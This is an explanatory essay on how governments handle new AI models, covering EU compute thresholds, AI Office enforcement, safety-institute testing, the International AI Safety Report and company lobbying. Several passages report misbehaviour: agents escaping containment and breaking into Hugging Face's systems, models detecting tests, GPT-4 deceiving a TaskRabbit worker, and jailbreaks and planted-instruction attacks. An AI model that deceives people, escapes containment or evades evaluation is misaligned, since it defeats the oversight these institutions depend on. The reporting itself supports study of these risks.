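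Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published other results in four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. One paper described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers judged that it did not break the American standards, and the US standards agency reached a similar view on 3 December. Any government with competent mathematicians could check their work. Publication was easier here because the attack did not threaten the standards, whereas the secret findings might.

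In September Altman had asked the Security Council for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and experts could share new vulnerabilities. No such channel was open to every state when his company made its discovery. A duty to test models before deployment would not have created one, since the companies had not deployed these models and may not deploy them for months.

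## How do new models trigger rules and reviews that already exist?

Many new models now set off work that officials planned in advance, though most cause no emergency meeting. A developer whose model is large enough has to notify the European Commission. Testers in London and Washington may get access to the model before its launch, and the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report may have to revise their conclusions. Governments set up these routines after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a release can now trigger them with few people outside the field noticing.

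### How to estimate training computation

Legislators wanted a criterion that a developer could check before anyone knew what a model could do. They settled on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. A developer can estimate the computation with a short formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Predicting each token of training text takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

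For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, it is 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Estimate | Compared with the EU line (10^25) | Compared with the former US line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Nearly four times as much | 38 percent |
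| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 33 percent | 3 percent |

Meta also published the total number of operations used to train Llama. DeepSeek's total is believable given its chip time. Spread over nearly 2.8 million chip-hours, it works out to about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 cost only about a twentieth as much as V3's training, so including it would hardly change the result.

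Meta's Llama 3.1 exceeded the EU's compute threshold in July 2024 without much political reaction. DeepSeek's R1 was well below it but led to bans and a stock market fall. A compute threshold catches only models that are expensive to train, and R1 alarmed people largely because it was cheap.

### The American line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered training runs above 10^26 FLOP and companies that host very large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the cluster thresholds as 10^20 operations per second and a network speed of 100 gigabits per second. Running at full speed, a cluster at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days, so officials would have known about most machines capable of a run that large.

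After President Trump revoked the order, California's legislature used the same 10^26 figure in a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

### Has the EU changed its threshold?

The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, although the EU had just amended other parts of the AI Act. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to an update.

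The case for a higher threshold starts from the Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities", which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, but the threshold has not changed since December 2023. Training computation grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025). If that pace continued, the largest training runs of April 2026 used some 25 to 40 times as much computation as those of December 2023. Raising the threshold to 10^26, as some researchers propose, would therefore only partly restore its original selectivity.

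Limited staffing is also a practical reason. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 people, which is few for tens of frontier models.

The opposite argument, for lowering the threshold, is that as training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach any given ability, including a dangerous one. A model that could help someone attack a power grid does not become safer when developers release larger models. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons to amend the threshold, and these could justify lowering it as easily as raising it.

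Neither change would cover the computation a model uses while answering, which is how reasoning models gain much of their ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU rule nor the revoked American one attaches any duty to this computation. The paper also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier model while staying under a training threshold. Developers can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model they already have, or let a model compute for longer on each answer. Officials also depend on developers to report their own computation honestly.

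### Can the Commission designate a smaller model?

Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

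An annex to the Act lists the criteria, only one of which concerns computation. The others include the size of the model and its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, and its number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this route to a model that generates proteins. ESM3's developers trained it with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could still designate it, partly because of its unusual inputs and outputs. A biology model is a good test because its possible dangers have little to do with how much text it was trained on.

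Designation is therefore the better legal way to handle a model like R1. But officials first have to notice the model, gather evidence and make a decision that a company may challenge in court. They are most likely to start with models already in the news, so designation depends partly on news coverage in a way that a fixed numerical threshold does not.

### What a developer has to do in the EU

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that its model will pass it. Companies plan their training runs, so they will usually know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model months before the public does.

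Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Uuk notes that providers of free and open-source models need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, unless their model carries systemic risk. A new open model of R1's size would therefore face fairly light duties unless the Commission designated it as carrying systemic risk.

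Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, try to make them fail, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The Act describes these duties only briefly. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 explains in more detail how companies that sign it can meet them.

Under the Code, a company writes a framework that sets out which risks it will accept and when during development it will test again. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that the company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so. For each model, the company also submits a report with its test results and its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Deadlines for first reports of serious incidents range from two days, for major disruption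 of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days, for some other harms.

More than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined and has to demonstrate compliance another way. For models released before August 2025, including R1 and Llama 3.1, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

A company that has sent in its documents can release the model without waiting for approval. If the AI Office disagrees, it has to intervene after the release.

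### The AI Office starts to enforce the rules

The duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own tests, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the preferred first step, with formal powers in reserve.

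The AI Office's new powers were useful even before they took effect. In the spring, when EU institutions could not get access to Anthropic's Mythos, a Commission spokesperson said the office would use the powers to obtain it if necessary, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The threat may have contributed to that offer, though banks and finance ministers were also pressing the company.

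Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He had found the office very cooperative until then. He reports that the office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their special duties.

Officials mainly asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access outside evaluators get, what companies do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor the model's use after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a summary of Euractiv's reporting. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. The Commission did not publish their names.

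The summer's incidents then gave the AI Office a harder case. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to both companies by 31 July, two days before it could compel either to answer. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

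The Scientific Panel held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October and contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, officials asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

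Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development. On this view, the AI Office can supervise a model once it is released but has no authority over an escape during pre-release testing.

Parts of the Act also support the opposite reading. According to one recital, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. The duty to notify also begins before release. A company with a model already on the market has continuing duties to manage risk, and a failure in its test environment is at least evidence of how well it does so. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules, although the lawyers' reading is closer to the definition. A court may have to choose between them if the AI Office ever imposes a penalty on this basis.

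By early December, publicly known enforcement was limited to requests for information. In an open letter to EU leaders, three research and campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several scientists, asked the Commission to go further if the answers are unsatisfactory, up to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computation and test results independently. This would address a weakness, because a developer can avoid the strictest duties by understating its computation.

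### How do the British and American institutes test models?

The AI Office can compel a company to open a model for testing, but the British and American institutes need the company's consent. In August 2024, the American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release.

In a typical test, the developer gives the institute access to a nearly finished model through a protected interface. It may also provide a version with weaker safeguards, so testers can measure what the model can do as well as what it refuses to do. The testers ask the model specialist questions, give it longer tasks in a closed computer environment, and try to get around its safeguards. They send their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to launch.

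In November 2024, for example, the two institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development before its release in October. The British team found that testers could routinely get around the safeguards it examined. Because the report came out after the launch, it could inform only later decisions.

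Much of what the British institute publishes combines results from many models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems since 2023. Models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. Testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, although this took hours instead of minutes on some newer models. Such reports help ministers see the direction of change but are of little use to a customer choosing between two products.

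The American centre does not need an agreement to test an open-weight model. In September 2025 it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, twelve times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider.

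*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments by the centre and by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By mid-2026, these assessments put the leading Chinese models about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. The range is probably wide because the assessments compared different tasks and models. The centre's findings are worth checking against other sources because it also has a mandate to promote American AI.

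Even a rough estimate of the gap helps officials. R1 shocked Washington partly because many politicians had assumed the US lead was much larger. A government that regularly measures the gap has less reason to be surprised by the next Chinese release. But the centre has stopped publishing its safety assessments, so other governments and the public can no longer count on seeing its results.

### How did reasoning models change the International AI Safety Report?

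The International AI Safety Report faces a different problem because models improve while it is being written. The text of the first full edition was finished in early December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced striking test results for o3, a reasoning model, and Yoshua Bengio, who leads the report, added a note about the model before publication on 29 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 nine days before publication, too late for the report to include a proper analysis.

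The report's central idea is an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before there is clear evidence of a risk may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait, they may be too late to prevent the harm. A yearly report makes the dilemma worse when its evidence is a year old.

In October 2025 Bengio's team therefore published a shorter "Key Update" between editions. It covered the abilities of reasoning models and new evidence that such systems are difficult to monitor and control. For example, some models could apparently detect that they were being tested, which makes a good result harder to trust. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November.

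The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. It was narrower than the first and concentrated on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capability. It dropped the first edition's separate sections on privacy, copyright, the environment and the concentration of the AI market. It still covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and effects on jobs, and it added a section on human autonomy. It also gave more space to how societies can withstand harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

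The narrower scope makes the report easier to keep current and closer to what governments at Bletchley had wanted. It also leaves out subjects that are important to countries without a frontier developer, although the UN's scientific panel can now take up some of them. No government has to act when an update appears. In practice, the report mainly gives officials in many countries the same starting point.

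### Do these routines make policy less dependent on headlines?

Kolt and colleagues argue that AI needs rules that can change with the evidence. They compare AI with other complex systems, such as epidemics and financial markets, in which small changes can spread quickly and unpredictably. A border closure works best early in an epidemic, when officials know least about the disease. They argue that AI regulators should likewise be able to act early and on a large scale with incomplete information, then adjust as they learn more.

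By this standard, the EU's design is reasonably good, since officials can revise both the threshold and the Code of Practice without amending the Act. Kolt and colleagues observe that such mechanisms do not specify what information should lead to a revision. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because even very detailed rules cannot anticipate everything.

Everyone involved can see that many more models are passing the compute threshold than in 2023. The Commission has the power to change the threshold but no deadline for deciding whether to, which has been a defect in practice. A compulsory yearly review would leave officials free to choose the number but require them to give reasons for keeping it.

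*A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) raises the more basic objection that legislators have fixed terms such as "general-purpose AI" and "systemic risk" too early, while their meanings are still unsettled. The paper favors what the OECD calls anticipatory governance, which builds forecasting, experiments and regular revision into ordinary work such as budgeting, and it cites trials in Finland.

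The dispute about escaped agents supports her view, since legislators defined the category to cover models on the market and the problem arose during testing. But a company that could be fined needs to know beforehand whether a rule applies to it. Fully provisional categories would make penalties hard to defend in court, so binding law needs some rigidity.

In the first months of enforcement, the AI Office acted partly on schedule and partly in response to news. Its August requests followed a timetable that legislators had fixed in 2024, and it would probably have sent something similar even if little had happened that summer. Its later questions about escaped agents were clearly a reaction to the news, but officials could send them under existing powers, without first holding a summit or drafting a bill. When alarming news broke in 2023, governments were still asking what institutions they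 should create. By 2026 the EU already had an institution that could ask the companies what had happened.

Routines also need continuing political support. A president could end the American reporting duty by signing an order, while European legislators would need a majority to abolish theirs. And each routine covers only the cases its designers foresaw. The developer of another small, cheap and surprisingly capable model like R1 would not have to notify the AI Office, so ministers would probably still learn about it from the news.

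## Do the companies that release models also set the agenda?

When ministers learn about a new model from the news, the first account usually comes from the company that made it. That company also chooses the release date, controls the access that government testers need, and may be lobbying the same ministers about AI rules. This gives it influence over what governments discuss, but the evidence that companies then get the policies they want is more mixed.

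### Choosing when and how to release

OpenAI's February 2023 post "Planning for AGI and beyond" argued that releasing imperfect systems gradually would give policymakers and institutions "time to understand what's happening" and to put regulation in place. The company released GPT-4 less than three weeks later. It had finished training the model the previous August, so for half a year only OpenAI, its partners and its testers knew that policymakers would soon have a new model to consider.

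The form of a release affects which officials respond. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a model that finds software flaws and gave it to companies that repair them, so bank supervisors and security agencies reacted first. If Anthropic had launched the same model publicly as a better programming assistant, the first questions might have been about programmers' jobs.

Companies have much more control over when they release a model than over the consequences. OpenAI probably did not plan to start a worldwide political debate when it released ChatGPT as a "research preview". In June 2026 the US government also limited companies' control over timing when it forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

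### Describing the risks and benefits

Developers usually publish a long document about a model's abilities and dangers on the day they release it. OpenAI's document for GPT-4 described a test in which the model pretended to have poor eyesight and got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Many retellings left out that a researcher carried out some of the steps for the model. The story became a standard example of AI deception, although outsiders could not repeat the test on the same version of the model.

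Outside reviewers sometimes find fault with companies' own risk reports. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a section on whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and then reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make.

Executives also write essays for a wider audience. Pérez-Urbina started with 19 executives and investors who have great power over AI and chose the seven who had written most, with two texts from each. He gave every text a score:

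adherence = points for trust in technology − points against it, per 1,000 words

Stronger claims, such as the promise of a near-utopian future, counted double. Ten of the 14 texts combined that promise with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. In 13, the writer admitted some risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical fix. In the fourteenth, a manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen admitted no risks. The most critical text was the speech Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave at Bletchley.

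The scoring partly builds in this result. Admitting a danger counts as one point against technological optimism, and then proposing a technical safeguard counts as two points for it, so an executive who sincerely recommends better model testing looks like a technological optimist. The sample is also centred on the United States and leaves out interviews, social media and speeches that weren't published as text, which excludes Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Pérez-Urbina did not try to measure whether the texts changed anybody's mind, so the study is evidence of what executives want officials to think, not of whether they persuade them.

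### Altman in Washington and OpenAI in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. Several senators, who were used to executives resisting regulation, praised him. In the weeks around the hearing he toured about two dozen cities worldwide and met leaders including Emmanuel Macron, Rishi Sunak, Ursula von der Leyen and Narendra Modi. In London on 24 May he said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

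On 20 June, *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had been lobbying on the Act since before it released ChatGPT. In a September 2022 paper, the company told European officials that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. A French draft from May 2022 would have applied most of the high-risk requirements to such models. As OpenAI had wanted, Parliament's June 2023 text did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, but it put separate duties on foundation models. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI influenced the result.

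Altman's two positions are compatible, because he wanted licences for future models above a threshold and lighter rules for the models his company was already selling. That combination would have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023, while it earned him a reputation as an executive who asks for regulation.

### Mistral and the French position

Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. A year later he helped found Mistral as an adviser and shareholder, and he campaigned against strict rules for foundation models. In September 2023 the French government appointed him and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to its committee on generative AI. Two months later France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models, using arguments close to Mistral's.

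This is probably the clearest case of a company's view becoming a government's. France also had its own reasons, since it had wanted national technology champions for decades and Mistral was the best candidate in years. The three governments got only part of what they wanted, because the final law contains binding duties.

Less than four weeks after ambassadors approved the Act in February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new model whose weights it did not release. This angered members of the European Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's open alternative to the large American companies. Legislators would have weighed the company's arguments differently if they had known about the deal, though the announcement does not prove that those arguments were insincere.

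Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations attended 84 of them, civil society groups 12 and academics one. The count is good evidence of who gets a hearing, but officials may not act on what they hear.

### Lobbying money in the United States

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter, so the trend there is easier to follow. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. They spent more than half of this in the second quarter, a combined record of $3.17 million (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI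 and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*).

Lobbying spending continued to rise. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the American watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* puts first-quarter spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $2.6 million that quarter, going by their half-year figures.

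Companies also try to influence AI policy through campaign money. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes political action committees backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that tried to block state AI rules and defeat legislators who propose them. Anthropic, however, endorsed California's 2025 law on frontier models, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. An advocate quoted by POGO therefore overstated the case in complaining that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", and POGO also notes that some companies want more oversight.

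These sums measure effort, and neither side had gained much from its spending by early December. Congress had passed neither a major bill on frontier AI nor the ban on state laws that OpenAI wanted.

### Seats at summits and access to models

Governments also invite companies because they need people who understand the technology. Britain invited about forty companies and industry bodies to Bletchley, and slightly more universities and civil society groups. More than 100 unions, rights groups and researchers complained in an open letter that the guest list left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. On the second day, a much smaller group of governments and developers discussed testing, the summit's most practical subject. That evening Sunak interviewed Musk on stage.

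The UN has also consulted AI company executives. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the Secretary-General's 2023 advisory body, whose members included OpenAI's chief technology officer and Microsoft's head of responsible AI. Three years later, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council.

Foundations, as well as companies, lend expertise to policymakers. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with extreme risks from AI, was helping to pay for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. A congressional office with no AI specialist may welcome the help, but it is also likely to start from the helper's view of the problem.

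Access to unreleased models is harder to replace than expertise, since a government can hire specialists but cannot inspect weights it does not have. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. Britain had no legal power to require it to, although the EU's AI Office has had such a power since August for models on the European market.

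### Did extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Critics of the 2023 warnings think the warnings put the wrong problem on the agenda. Four researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, answered the pause letter nine days after its date in a statement published by the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded. They pointed to harms that companies were already causing: exploited workers, data taken without consent, a flood of synthetic media and power concentrated in a few hands. Other critics have since developed the full argument, which rests on three premises.

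One argument is that present harms are documented while extreme ones are speculative. This was a strong point in 2023, when nobody could name a case of a model escaping its developer's control. It is weaker after the summer of 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in a small-scale loss of control, though human extinction remains a forecast.

Another premise is that attention is limited, so discussing extinction leaves less time for addressing discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this on the public in a 2025 paper. In three survey experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.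 The study measured only the public's reactions, shortly after reading. Citizens can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but policymakers with limited time to legislate may have to choose between them.

Bruinsma and colleagues found a similar pattern in Swedish opinion pieces. After ChatGPT's launch, pieces on short-term risks increased more than pieces on long-term ones. Of the 15 pieces by people in companies, only one was about long-term risk, and nine were not about risk at all. Computer scientists wrote none of the pieces on long-term risk. One of the researchers had co-written an article in the sample whose title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems, so a colleague classified it. The study covers one country's newspapers and does not test what caused the pattern.

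Kahn (2026) writes in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that US politicians debating AI regulation before September 2026 talked about data centres, jobs, education, mental health, discrimination and civil liberties. He exaggerates a little, because the Bletchley summit was largely about catastrophe. But even that week, Kamala Harris said in London that losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm is existential for an old man.

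Critics' best evidence comes from small specialised bodies. The British institute dropped bias from its work in 2025, and the second International AI Safety Report left out separate sections on privacy and copyright. A body with a fixed staff does have to set priorities, and in both cases the priority was severe risks. Other organisations can take up the remaining issues, though they may have less money and less access to models.

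The last premise is that talk of superhuman machines makes the companies look better, because it presents their products as immensely powerful and shifts blame from the firms' decisions to the machines. Pérez-Urbina's finding about technical fixes supports part of this, since a company that defines the problem as the model's behavior is also the natural supplier of the fix.

Defenders answer that many of the people giving the warnings have no product to sell. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Of the 19 executives and investors on Pérez-Urbina's list, only Musk signed the pause letter. The industry did not invent the message, but the critics are right that it took the message up, since the company heads signed the later statement on extinction.

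Defenders also point out that the EU AI Act covers both kinds of harm, with rules for hiring tools and rules for models with systemic risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses, which address present harms, while those for general-purpose models had already begun to apply. But it cited missing technical standards and costs for business, which had little to do with fear of extinction. In 2025 economic growth was the main issue competing with present harms for officials' attention, and it also pushed extreme risks aside at the Paris summit.

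### Are the warnings marketing or a barrier to rivals?

Calling a model dangerous also advertises it as powerful, so a company's warnings can be suspected of being marketing. That suspicion was strong in September 2026, when Anthropic was close to going public and OpenAI was considering it. Altman said that month that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of concerns about the safety of the latest models, though Kahn notes a hint that the business was not ready either.

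According to the barrier argument, large companies want rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Andreessen made this argument in June 2023, using an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers for profit. In Andreessen's version, worried researchers are the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies are the bootleggers. He also had money at stake, because his firm invests in start-ups that would face the barrier.

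A licence costs roughly the same for a company with billions in revenue as for a ten-person laboratory, so Altman's licensing proposal to the Senate could have helped OpenAI against newcomers. The slowdown that he and Amodei both supported in September 2026 raises the same worry. Amodei said that some coordination between the companies would need an exemption from antitrust law, which exists partly to stop leading firms from agreeing to hold back. A regulator could safely approve such an agreement only if it could check that the companies were slowing down for the stated reason.

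The theory that companies wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors fits less well with what they did in private and with the measures governments adopted. OpenAI's 2022 paper asked for lighter rules, but a company that wanted a barrier should have asked for heavier ones. Governments' compute thresholds exempt nearly all small developers, and the American review framework of 2026 exempts open-weight models, the competitors that the barrier was supposed to stop.

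Anthropic's experience is the strongest counterexample to the idea that AI companies give warnings only to gain an advantage. In October 2025, David Sacks of the White House accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Eight months later, the same government took Anthropic's best public model offline, and the company's own description of what such models could do had made this easier to justify. If Anthropic's only aim was to gain an advantage, the strategy failed badly. It may have miscalculated, so the episode doesn't settle why companies give warnings, but it does show that warnings can hurt them.

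A company's warning can be true even if it serves the company's interests, so officials do better to ask whether someone without a stake can check it. Other companies could examine the flaws that Mythos had found in their software, but they could not check a claim about how fast AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. The need to check such claims is the main reason to give outsiders access to AI companies.

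### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents and a week of public warnings by current and former employees, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic. Altman then promised "employee-level" access at OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies also accepted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that President Trump had asked for. Its signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

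Negotiating the terms took longer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, so they discussed having employees watch them at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. These concerns are hard to resolve because facts about how a company trains its models may be both its most valuable secrets and the best evidence of risk.

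| Agreement | Team and length | Access | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic's risk assessments and the evidence behind them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Limited to an agreed scope | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Limited to an agreed scope | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |

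Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report reasoned conclusions. Anthropic can remove confidential details but cannot veto METR's conclusions. Boero (2026) also reports the lack of a veto in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore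 know roughly what is missing, which is much better than an unmarked gap, but they still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme falls short of the pledge.

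Some assessors negotiated protection against being used just for appearances. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions for its staff before they have any findings.

Under these arrangements, the companies still decide who examines them and on what terms. In September OpenAI published its own list of four areas to assess and seven principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for another evaluation, and admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic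 is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but an AI company, unlike a bank, can dismiss its examiners. Only a law could guarantee access, and the SAFE AI Act would do so by putting government evaluators inside the companies.

### Public computing and open lobbying

Researchers outside the companies also need computers large enough to study advanced models. The US National Science Foundation began piloting a shared national AI research resource in January 2024, and Britain opened its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in 2025. Such machines let universities test open-weight models without the developers' permission, which could reduce governments' dependence on companies for expertise, but they do not help with closed models. The American pilot also relied partly on computing time and credits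 donated by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, so it was not fully independent of AI companies.

The easiest remedy would be to require disclosure of lobbying. American lobbying reports list how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but usually not what it asked for. The EU's register has a similar gap. *TIME* got OpenAI's 2022 paper only through a freedom-of-information request, and its article appeared six days after the European Parliament had voted. If officials had to publish every written submission on a draft law when they received it, opponents could respond before the vote.
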